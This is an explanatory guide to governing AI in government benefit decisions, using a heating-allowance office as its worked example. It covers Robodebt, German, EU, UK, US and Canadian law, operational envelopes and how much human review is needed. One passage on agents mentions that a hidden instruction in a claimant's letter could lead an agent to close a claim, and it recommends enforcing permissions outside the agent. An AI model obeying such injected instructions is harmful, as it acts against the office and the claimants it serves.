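Australia's Parliament authorised automated migration decisions in 2001 by adding section 495A to the Migration Act, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. As Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) summarises it, the section lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to do anything the minister may or must do under "designated migration law". The program's decision then counts as the minister's own.

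Staff still have to trace the power that the clause applies to. In 2012 Senator Cash asked what authority there was for using a program for SkillSelect, a system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The immigration department first identified the part of the Act that gives the minister power to issue invitations, then explained that this part belongs to designated migration law. An entry that cites only section 495A would omit the power to issue invitations. Similar clauses can be narrower. Section 101B in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* covers only action under one part of that Act and the instruments made for it, so an official couldn't rely on it for a decision under another part.

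The department told The Koala News, in *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*, that for more than 20 years programs have made some of the decisions to grant visas, but that an officer always makes the decision to refuse. This practice protects applicants from the worst mistakes. However, section 495A does not distinguish between grants and refusals, so the department could change the practice without an amendment.

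### Whether the law leaves discretion

Discretion is the room a law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. The heating office has no discretion if it must refuse every household whose income is above a fixed limit. If it may waive an overpayment in a case of hardship, it does have discretion, because an official has to judge what counts as hardship and whether to waive the debt.

Germany uses this distinction to limit full automation. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room to judge whether the facts meet a legal standard, as an examiner does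 when marking a paper. The Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) changed the Act's rules on electronic documents and deadlines, but not section 35a.

Section 35a does not authorise automation by itself. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that each field needs its own provision, so that authorities automate only suitable procedures. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee, again only where they have no discretion. Tax and social benefits have separate codes. Tax authorities may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The social code has a similar provision, and a German heating office would probably start there.

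Even a fixed rule can produce a wrong decision when the form has no field for a relevant fact. A bill in Baden-Württemberg's state parliament addressed this by requiring authorities to consider relevant facts that the person concerned provides and that the automatic procedure would not have found. An office can do the same by having an official review any claim that includes a written explanation.

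The larger weakness of section 35a is its narrow scope. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities have barely used fully automated systems, partly because the conditions are so strict, but that tools for preparing or suggesting decisions are already common and face few legal barriers. A program that issues a refusal has to meet both conditions. If the same program drafts the refusal for an official to sign, section 35a does not apply, even if the official signs every draft.

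### What evidence the decision needs: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency has authority to use computers but lacks the evidence for its decisions. Under the scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the welfare department compared the yearly earnings employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings people had reported when claiming benefits. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

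A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights:

| | What happened while she claimed | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
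| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

The scheme was unlawful because entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which a yearly average does not show. The department could recover money only if it had grounds to be satisfied that the person owed it, but the scheme in effect made people disprove the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that the information behind her debt could not have satisfied a decision maker that the debt existed.

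In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention this advice. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

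In June 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid that money, added A$112 million under the settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

*Law at the Speed of AI* fairly cites Robodebt as automated decision-making without adequate legal control, but the department did have a law on automation. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, quoted in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), allowed a computer to do what an official could lawfully do. No official could lawfully have raised a debt from averaged income alone, so the debts would have been unlawful even if a person had signed each letter. An office that asked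 only whether the law permits automation would have missed this and cleared the scheme.

### Verification and notice in American law

US law has had a rule against this kind of error since 1988, when Congress amended the Privacy Act to regulate computer matching. The rule, 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), applies when an agency compares sets of computerised records to check eligibility for a federal benefit or to recover payments. The agency may not stop, reduce or finally refuse a payment because of a match until it has taken three steps:

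1. It independently verifies the information. In some cases the agency's data integrity board can waive this, if the data show only who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board has a high degree of confidence in their accuracy.
2. It sends the person a notice of what it found and how to contest it.
3. It waits for the response period that the benefit programme sets, or for 30 days if there is none.

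Verifying income includes confirming how much it was, whether the person actually had the use of it, and over what period. Robodebt's income averages would have failed the check on the period. An agency may act sooner if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

These steps take time. If the heating office matched its 20,000 claims against wage records and 1,000 conflicted, verifying each at 30 minutes would take 500 hours. The statute does not require a person to do the verifying, so AI could reduce this time by requesting payslips and comparing them with the wage record. But a tool that only rereads the matched record has not checked anything independently. It is less clear whether a second tool's reading of a payslip is enough, and the office should ask a lawyer before relying on it.

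The rule doesn't cover a tool that reads only what the claimant sent, because such a tool performs no match. Other protections may still apply. For instance, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before an agency ends their payments.

### Reasons and hearings

A claimant who doesn't know why an office refused an allowance can't challenge the decision, and a court can't easily review it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises work by the law professors Calo and Citron, who found that agencies' automated tools can produce outputs without understandable explanations and leave records with too little detail for a judge to review.

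Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that American courts often lack the expertise to judge an agency's conclusion, so they check whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. This requirement is hard to meet with language models. If one model scores a claim and another writes the refusal letter, the letter may cite a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the score. The office should have the letter draw its reasons from recorded findings, such as those on income and address, and a system that can't record findings shouldn't write refusals.

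Some older laws instead relax safeguards for automated decisions. Since 1976, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities skip the hearing, and in some circumstances the reasons, when they issue decisions with automatic equipment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think technology has made the exception for reasons unnecessary, and cite a legal commentary that calls it dead law. They would also revise the exception for hearings. An agency that finds a similar exception in its own law should probably not use it, because people need the reasons more when a decision is automated.

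### Laws on automated decisions

The restriction on decisions by software alone is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A public office can rarely use the first two, because claimants have no contract with it and consent means little from someone who needs the money. It therefore generally needs a law, which is one reason for the German rule that each field must have its own provision. Since *SCHUFA*, a score can itself be the restricted decision. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an agency should check the consolidated text.

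Austria has recently moved to create such a law. Its procedural code ruled out full automation by requiring a person to approve every official decision, according to explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament. On 23 September 2026, the National Council, the lower house, voted for an amendment that permits fully automated decisions and allows people to receive benefits without applying, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

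Some laws forbid certain uses of AI outright. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour or character and then uses the rating to treat them badly in unrelated matters.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Two definitions determine which decisions the new articles cover.

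A "significant decision" is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. This is a much higher threshold than the middle tier of the heating office's inventory, and would mostly match its high-impact class. The definition covers both good and bad outcomes, so granting the allowance counts as well as refusing it. The parallel rules for law enforcement are narrower, because they require a "similarly significant" effect to be adverse.

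Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if no person played a meaningful part in it. The Act does not fully define meaningful involvement, but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London councils' technology body and a law firm, advises that a token check is not enough and that reviewers need to be competent and act in good time. For the heating office, that would mean an official who sees the claim before the refusal goes out, understands what the tool does, and has the time and authority to reach a different answer. The law enforcement rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) also let ministers specify by regulation that a given kind of involvement is or is not meaningful, and the general rules contain a similar power. An entry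 that relies on human involvement should therefore cite any such regulations in force.

If a significant decision is solely automated, the agency must provide safeguards. A guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, also titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists them: information about the decision, a chance to comment on it and challenge it, and human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based even partly on special-category data, such as health records. A tool that reads a claimant's whole file may therefore be subject to these limits because of one medical letter, which is another reason for the office to send the tool only what it needs.

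Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the reform removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where special-category data is involved. The safeguards let anyone request human intervention, but claimants have to ask for it, possibly while they are without heating, and people who struggle with official letters are the least likely to ask. The American matching rule protects them better because the agency has to verify the match and wait before it stops payments.

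### Can AI support discretion without fettering it?

Courts in Britain, Australia and elsewhere forbid officials to fetter their discretion, which means applying a fixed rule and refusing to consider the individual case. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports an Australian parliamentary committee's warning that automation in these areas may "operate as a fetter on discretionary power by inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". The committee asked the minister for an assurance that the tool would not completely automate discretionary decisions.

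A tool that only recommends could have the same effect. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their legal discretion and accept the algorithm's suggestion uncritically. The decision would then be issued in an official's name without the individual judgement the law requires.

*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues instead that AI redistributes discretion among institutions, professional roles and citizens, and that in many cases discretion and accountability can both increase. If a tool collects the documents, an official may have more time to consider hardship. The tool's logs can also record how officials follow, change or contest its recommendations, which paper files seldom do.

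Officials also relied on fixed policies long before AI, and courts have accepted them. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a British ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 apiece. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because a ministry may have a policy as long as it is willing to listen to someone with something new to say. By that standard, a recommendation need not fetter an official's discretion. But the company could read the £25 rule and argue against it. A learned model's policy may be invisible to both the official and the claimant, so neither can easily tell when a case falls outside it.

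AI can therefore support discretion, most safely by helping with facts. A German draft law, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), takes roughly this approach. Tools could point out contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements in an application, while staff would remain responsible for the legal assessment and the decision. Software could compare an asylum seeker's statements with public internet data only where there are reasonable doubts about a statement that matters, and staff would have to evaluate every result. The Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) reports that a government bill with the same aim was before parliament by October. Even a flag can mislead an official, since trauma can make a truthful account inconsistent, but the official can at least check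 it against the file.

If an office wants recommendations too, it should look at cases where the claimant raises something that isn't a factor in the tool's recommendations. Suppose the heating tool recommends refusing 200 hardship waivers, and 50 of the claimants mention a recent bereavement, which the tool leaves out. If officials used to grant about 20 of every 50 such requests and now grant 2, the recommendations are probably fettering their discretion. The office should then withdraw the recommendations and keep the summary of facts.

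### The constraint code

Staff record the result of the legal check as one of four codes:

- May not use: a law forbids AI, or the data it needs, for this decision.
- Needs legal advice: staff can't find the power, or can't answer one of the five questions with confidence.
- May recommend only: AI may gather facts, summarise or suggest, but an official decides. This applies if the law leaves discretion or requires a person, or if the decision needs a legal basis for automation and has none.
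- May automate: the office has the power and the necessary evidence, the law leaves no discretion, the system can meet every duty on notice and reasons, and automation is either authorised or needs no authority.

They try the codes in that order and stop at the first that fits. Suppose the heating office's Act gives the power to refuse claims to the head of claims, who may delegate it to officers. A regulation lets software decide whether a claim arrived in time, but the Act also allows an official to accept a late claim for good cause. Some of the entries would be:

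| Decision | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which team gets a letter | May automate | The choice changes nobody's entitlement and needs no statutory power. |
| Refuse a late claim, no explanation given | May automate | The regulation authorises it, and the deadline is fixed. |
| Refuse a late claim, explanation given | May recommend only | An official must decide whether the cause is good. |
| Refuse because income is too high | May recommend only | The limit leaves no discretion, but no law lets software refuse. |
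| Waive an overpayment for hardship | May recommend only | The Act leaves discretion. |
| Rate a claimant's honesty from patterns in old files | May not use | The law that lets the office analyse old files forbids using the results to judge individuals. |
| Close a held claim after 28 days | Needs legal advice | Staff have found no power to close a claim. |

The ban on rating honesty copies a limit in the German draft. The draft would let authorities analyse past cases to improve their procedures, but not to assess or predict an individual's behaviour.

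The code shows the most automation the law permits, and the office may choose to automate less. Refusing a late claim is a high-impact decision, so the office may want an official to make it even though the regulation allows software to. Each code needs a note of the provision it relies on, who checked it and when, because the law can change. A code that staff wrote for a British agency in January 2026 could have been out of date on 5 February, when the new articles came into force.

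"Needs legal advice" should be temporary, with a named lawyer and a deadline, and the office should not use the tool for the decision until the lawyer answers. The heating office should therefore stop the system from closing held claims now. If the lawyer finds no power to close them, the 400 claims the system closes each year may legally still be open, and the office may owe those households a decision.

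## Setting an operational envelope for each decision

By this stage each entry has an impact class, a data rating and a legal code. The heating office uses them to set an operational envelope, the written limits within which the AI may act. Each of the three determines different limits, so the office doesn't need to merge them into one grade. The legal code sets the most the AI may do. Within that limit, the impact class determines how much of the work officials do themselves and how thoroughly the office tests the tool. The data rating determines what the tool may read, where it runs and who sees its output.

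### How the three classifications combine

Staff start with the legal code. If it is "may not use" or "needs legal advice", there is no envelope to write, and the tool stays away from the decision. For the other two codes, they look up the impact class:

| Impact class | May automate | May recommend only |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The tool acts alone, and staff check a sample. | The tool recommends, and an official decides after a brief check. |
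| Significant | The tool acts within caps, and a clerk can reverse what it does. | The tool recommends, and an official decides after looking at the relevant document. |
| High-impact | The tool prepares the case, and an official decides. | The same. |

The table is stricter than the law for high-impact decisions. An office could relax it for favourable outcomes. Australia's immigration department, for example, lets programs grant some visas but leaves every refusal to an officer. A wrong grant usually does less harm than a wrong refusal, but a household may later have to repay money it has already spent, so the envelope should cap the amount a program can grant.

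Staff then apply the data rating, which can require a more secure system, fewer readers or shorter logs. The rating doesn't change the decision-maker set in the table, because the legal code already reflects any law on sensitive data that requires an official to decide.

An agency that wants a single grade could instead take the highest of the three ratings, or add them up. Letter routing shows the difference. Suppose the office receives 60,000 letters a year and has rated their confidentiality as high, because a few contain the addresses of women's refuges. On a scale from 1 (least restrictive) to 3, routing scores 1 for the law, 1 for impact and 3 for data:

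| Rule | Score | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | None | The tool routes letters alone, on a system with the strongest protection. |
| Highest rating | 3 | An official routes every letter. At a minute each, this takes 1,000 hours a year. |
| Sum of the ratings | 5 out of 9 | The tool routes letters with regular checks by a clerk, on a system with middling protection. |

Grading by the highest rating wastes staff time, and grading by the sum leaves the refuge addresses with too little protection. Neither method can distinguish this decision from a very different one. If the law also lets software use public weather readings to choose which districts get emergency payments, that choice scores 1, 3 and 1. It has the same highest rating of 3 and the same sum of 5, but it needs an official's decision and hardly any secrecy.

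An agency with only a few tools might still use the highest rating and accept the wasted hours because the rule is simpler.

### The parts of an envelope

Most of an envelope's eight parts are clear from their names, but approvals and escalation are easy to confuse. An approval is a step the tool always waits for, while escalation sends an unusual case to a person. Forbidden actions need their own row because software often comes with functions the office never meant to use, such as closing a claim.

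These are model envelopes for one decision in each class:

| Part | Routine: route a letter | Significant: hold a claim for a missing document | High-impact: refuse because income is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Assign the letter to a listed team | Place a hold and tell the claimant which document is missing | Work out yearly income and recommend an outcome, with the source of each figure |
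| Forbidden actions | Delete, answer or delay a letter | Refuse or close a claim, or renew a hold | Issue a refusal |
| Data and tools | The letter, on a system approved for medical information | The list of documents received, without the rest of the file | Income documents only |
| Amount and volume | 400 letters a day | One hold per claim, for five working days at most | 30 recommendations a week, the most that officials have time to review |
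| Approvals | None | A clerk, for any longer hold | An official, for every refusal, after opening the evidence |
| Escalation | Urgent or unclear letters go to a clerk the same day | Claimants who report having no heating go to a clerk at once | Claims with irregular earnings or a written explanation go to an official without a recommendation |
| Stop conditions | More than 4 errors in a weekly sample of 200 | Wrong holds exceed one in twenty of the week's claims | An audit finds more than 2 errors in 100 recommendations, or officials skip the evidence in over a tenth of cases |
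| Expiry | After one year | 31 October, before winter payments begin | After six months, or when the income limit changes |

The hold's envelope expires in October because the same hold may be high-impact in December. The office then has to either write a stricter envelope, perhaps with a clerk approving each hold, or switch the tool off for the winter.

Staff should work out what a stop condition will do before they adopt it. If the routing tool's true error rate is 1%, a weekly sample of 200 will contain five or more errors by chance about one week in twenty, so the office will stop a sound tool two or three times a year. If the rate climbs to 4%, the office will stop the tool in the first week about nine times out of ten. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake but take more of a clerk's time.

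The envelope also has to cover what happens after a tool stops. When the hold tool stops, its existing holds should lapse and the claims should go to a clerk. Otherwise, stopping a faulty tool would leave households waiting for their money.

### AI-GRACE and its five levels

The list of parts owes a good deal to a framework for AI agents published in September 2026. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose that an organisation write an "Agent Operating Envelope" before it deploys an agent. It covers permitted and prohibited actions, approvals, data, tools, operating limits, duration, escalation and revocation. They summarise how much independence the envelope allows with five "Risk-Aligned Independence Levels":

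| Level | What the agent may do | Example from the heating office |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Assist | Find, summarise or present information | Show an official the wage slips |
| 1: Recommend | Recommend an action, which a person decides on and carries out | Recommend a refusal |
| 2: Act with approval | Carry out each consequential action once a person approves it | Send the refusal after an official approves it |
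| 3: Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval | Hold claims for up to five days |
| 4: High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision | Manage the whole search for missing documents across several systems |

A decision coded "may recommend only" can go up to level 1, and probably to level 2 if the official's approval is a real decision. Cuneo and colleagues make clear that the level doesn't measure danger, and even a level 0 summary can lead to a wrong refusal.

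In the framework, a risk score does not mechanically determine the level. This approach suits an organisation that can examine a few agents in depth. An agency with hundreds of decisions needs a default level for each class, with exceptions recorded in writing, or its managers will argue every case from the beginning.

The paper's example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and pays them at level 2. The client approves an exact payee, amount and date, and the payment service rejects the payment if any of these later changes. The heating office should apply the same rule. If a claimant uploads a new wage slip a minute after an official approves a refusal, the approval should lapse because it applied to an earlier version of the file.

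Cuneo and colleagues state that AI-GRACE "has not been empirically validated", and an example about a fictional bank can't show whether the method leads to better decisions. It is a sensible checklist, but an agency that adopts it should measure the results itself.

### Requiring more certainty for graver actions

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, published a more mathematical version of the same idea in April. They set four conditions for an action: the system has understood the task, its evidence is admissible, its method is permitted, and it has the authority to act. An action *a* is inside the "delegation envelope" if

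P(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here P is the probability given the information the system has so far, R(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is the certainty required at that severity. α never falls as severity grows. The system acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. In the paper's example, a travel agent may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if the new fare is at most $200 more than the old one, but it must not buy the ticket without approval.

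Suppose the heating office requires a 95% probability that all four conditions are met before the tool can route a letter, and 99% before it can hold a claim. If the tool assigns each condition a probability of 98%, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all four are met is about 92% (0.98⁴), which is too low for either action. To hold the claim, the tool would need a probability of about 99.75% for each condition.

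It is hard to find a probability the office can trust. A model may report 99% confidence and be wrong far more than 1% of the time, so the office has to compare the model's confidence with its results. The office would need about 300 holds in a row without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%. Probabilities also can't establish legal authority, because the office can't close claims without a power in the Act, however certain the model is. Armesto and Kolb also offer a simpler version of the formula in which each condition is either met or not. The office should use that version for the law and keep probabilities for questions of fact, such as whether a document is missing. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the formula.

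### What the American rules require

For high-impact AI, existing rules already determine part of the envelope. OMB sets seven minimum practices in M-25-21:

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it adds to the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks. An agency that can't see the model or its code can query the service and study the outputs. | Error rates from which to set limits |
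| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, effects, costs and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the tool reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. | A signatory and an expiry date |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Stop conditions |
| Training | Train operators periodically on the particular system | Who may give approvals |
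| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Approvals, and what happens after a stop |
| Remedies | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | A route for disputed cases |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | More grounds for escalation |

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. Phrases such as "where appropriate" are open to wide interpretation, and the envelope is a good place to replace them with commitments an auditor can check.

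According to OMB, requiring human approval isn't always the safe choice. Its example is an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person would defeat the purpose. An agency using such a mechanism must still determine who oversees it and who is accountable for it.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and track the certification centrally. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB doesn't define "limited" with a number, so an office should set its own limits, such as 500 claims over 60 days, with no extension unless the chief AI officer recertifies the pilot.

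Canada has no such gap, because its directive covers any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, according to the government's scope guide. This is the better rule for grave decisions, since a household wrongly refused help goes without heat whether or not the system is a pilot. The American exemption makes more sense for tools that people can decline without losing anything.

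A chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a specific system after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify each waiver every year. The agency also publishes a summary with its reasons. The safeguard is mostly publicity, because a waiver can take effect without OMB's approval. In Canada, by contrast, a department must ask a government-wide architecture review board for an exception.

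### What Canada requires at each level

Canada attaches specific duties to each of its four impact levels. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The main duties below follow the wording proposed for that review in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). A department should take the exact terms from the directive now in force:

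| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system may decide. Staff check quality and can override it. | Same as Level I | A human makes the final decision. | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A general account on a public website | Also reasons to the client for any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
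| Training | Basic, for each role | Same as Level I | Recurring, including technical aspects | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV is well established. It also appears in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and *Law at the Speed of AI* described it as the rule in 2026. The proposal added that people must review the system's outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, which makes it harder to satisfy the rule with a signature alone. Another change would require departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct problems. The 2023 version required no approval for Levels I and II.

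The Canadian duties are easier to check than the American ones, because an auditor can see whether a deputy head signed. They also take time, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review alone. An agency that follows the heating office's method should tie the requirement for a human decision directly to the high-impact class, so that a low score can't remove it.

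### Agents that take many small steps

These rules fit a tool that produces one output per case. An agent that looks for missing documents, by contrast, might search the file, write to the claimant, read the reply, ask for a clearer copy and update the claim. If it takes 12 steps on each of 3,000 held claims a year, that is 36,000 steps. Approving each one would take 600 hours at a minute apiece, and reviewers would not read the last few thousand carefully.

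The office can approve a class of actions instead. It might let the agent ask for any document on a fixed list, in approved wording, up to twice per claim. This is level 3 in AI-GRACE. An official focuses on writing the limits and checking how the agent behaves within them.

Government oversight often isn't organised for that. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies. Separate data protection and security units typically approved a project at set moments, such as its launch or a new feature, and oversight largely ended there. The paper argues that agents need continuous oversight, mostly by the departments that use them, with some central control. Six people recruited through one AI course can't represent a whole government, but the argument doesn't depend heavily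 on the sample, because a unit that only approves projects at launch won't notice what an agent does months later.

Approving classes of actions has its own weakness, because individually harmless steps can add up to a serious result. Suppose an agent may hold a claim, move it to a slower queue, ask for a clearer copy and wait for a reply, and each step can delay the claim by up to five working days. Together, the four steps can delay a winter claim by 20 working days, or four weeks, without breaking any limit. Similarly, an agent that may correct underpayments of up to $40 without approval could pay one claimant $400 in ten corrections, or pay out $800,000 by correcting all 20,000 claims once.

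Armesto and Kolb prove, within their formal scheme, that permission for every step is necessary but not sufficient. The sequence also needs its own rules on order, cumulative risk and separation of duties. For example, an institution might let someone draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. Cuneo and colleagues also want the decision to deploy to cover sequences and total exposure.

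The heating office can do this by adding up the delay the agent's steps cause on each claim, stopping the agent when the total reaches five days, and limiting payments per claimant and per day. It should also classify the agent by the most serious result it can cause before a person steps in. An agent that can in effect end a claim is doing high-impact work, however small its steps are.

The limits should hold even if the agent misunderstands them. Cuneo and colleagues recommend enforcing serious prohibitions outside the agent where feasible. An agent instructed not to close claims may still close one if it misreads a letter or if someone hides a contrary instruction in the letter. It cannot do so if its account has no permission to close claims.

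### Are there enough people to review?

All this assumes that the office has officials with time to review. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop, many agencies' favourite safeguard, was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good risk management framework. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event, arguing that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences.

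Rojas has a point about capacity, since the German officials also described heavy workloads and said that colleagues saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. But the safeguards Rojas listed mainly protect networks. Continuous monitoring of a network would not reveal that a household had lost its allowance because the tool had misread a payslip.

Part of the answer is to review less, and to choose what to review by class. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends this in its checklist on human intervention. EDPS (2026) calls for formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter approaches where it is low. For the heating office, the saving might look like this:

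| Decision | Number a year | Minutes per check | Hours to check all | Hours under the envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing letters | 60,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 173 (a sample of 200 a week) |
| Holding claims | 3,000 | 10 | 500 | 300 (a sample, and every hold that reaches five days) |
| Refusing claims | 4,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 1,000 (all) |
| **Total** | | | **2,500** | **1,473** |

The envelopes save about two-fifths of the time without changing how refusals are reviewed. Speeding up the reviews would be a mistake, even for an office that still can't find 1,473 hours. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as meaningful only if a person's involvement improves the quality of decisions and isn't a "merely procedural formality". An official who approves a refusal every two minutes costs money and improves little, and the signature may persuade a claimant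 or a court that someone considered the case.

A federal agency could seek a waiver by arguing that oversight impedes critical operations. A general staff shortage seems a weak argument, because OMB requires a risk assessment of the specific system, but an agency that makes this argument must at least publish its justification.

It is more honest to let the number of reviewers limit how many refusals the tool recommends. If officials have 750 hours a year to review refusals, they can review 3,000 properly, and the tool should recommend no more than that. The other claims wait for an official, as they did before the office bought the tool. Waiting also hurts claimants, especially in winter, so the office should put the households most at risk first and tell its funders how long the queue is.

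## Turning the decision inventory into a public use case inventory

The heating office wrote its decision inventory for its own staff. The entries record which posts hold each power, where nobody has found a legal basis, and how many errors will lead the office to stop using a tool. The public inventory is shorter and must follow a government form, but the office can build most of it from the decision entries without questioning every team again.

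### The grouping rule

The office converts one list into the other in four steps:

1. It groups the decisions that one use of AI affects. A use is a purpose rather than a product, so a product with three purposes gets three entries.
2. It gives the use the highest impact class among those decisions.
3. It lists the decisions in the entry.
4. It gives the use an identifier that stays the same when the name changes.

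For the heating tool, the result might be:

| Use | Decisions it affects | Class of the use |
|---|---|---|
| H-01: sorting letters | Which team gets a letter (routine) | Routine |
| H-02: checking for missing documents | Whether to hold a claim (significant) | Significant |
| H-03: assessing claims | Which claim a clerk opens next (significant); whether to refuse because income is too high (high-impact); whether to refuse because the proof of address is not good enough (high-impact) | High-impact |

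The office gives each use the highest class among its decisions. If it used the most common class instead, a single entry covering the 60,000 letters it routes each year and the 4,000 claims it refuses would be classed as routine. The class of a use can also rise later. If the office's lawyer finds that it has the power to close held claims and the closures resume, H-02 will become high-impact, because each closure follows from a hold.

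A federal agency applies the same rule to OMB's question about high-impact AI, so a yes for any one decision means a yes for the whole use. This answer can differ from the impact class, as it does for a tool that only fetches files, so the public entry should give both and explain any difference in a sentence.

### What grouping hides

Suppose the office had put routing and refusals in one entry. If 600 of the 60,000 letters go to the wrong desk and 95 of the 4,000 refusals are wrong, the tool makes 695 errors in 64,000 cases. The office could truthfully call the tool 98.9% accurate, even though 8% of the income refusals are wrong.

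Even sensible groups of decisions can hide a change. H-03 is already high-impact, so its class would stay the same if the office also began using the tool to recommend hardship waivers. A reader might never learn of the new decision. Das and colleagues cite research that uncovered wrongful benefit denials that the system's register entry had not revealed.

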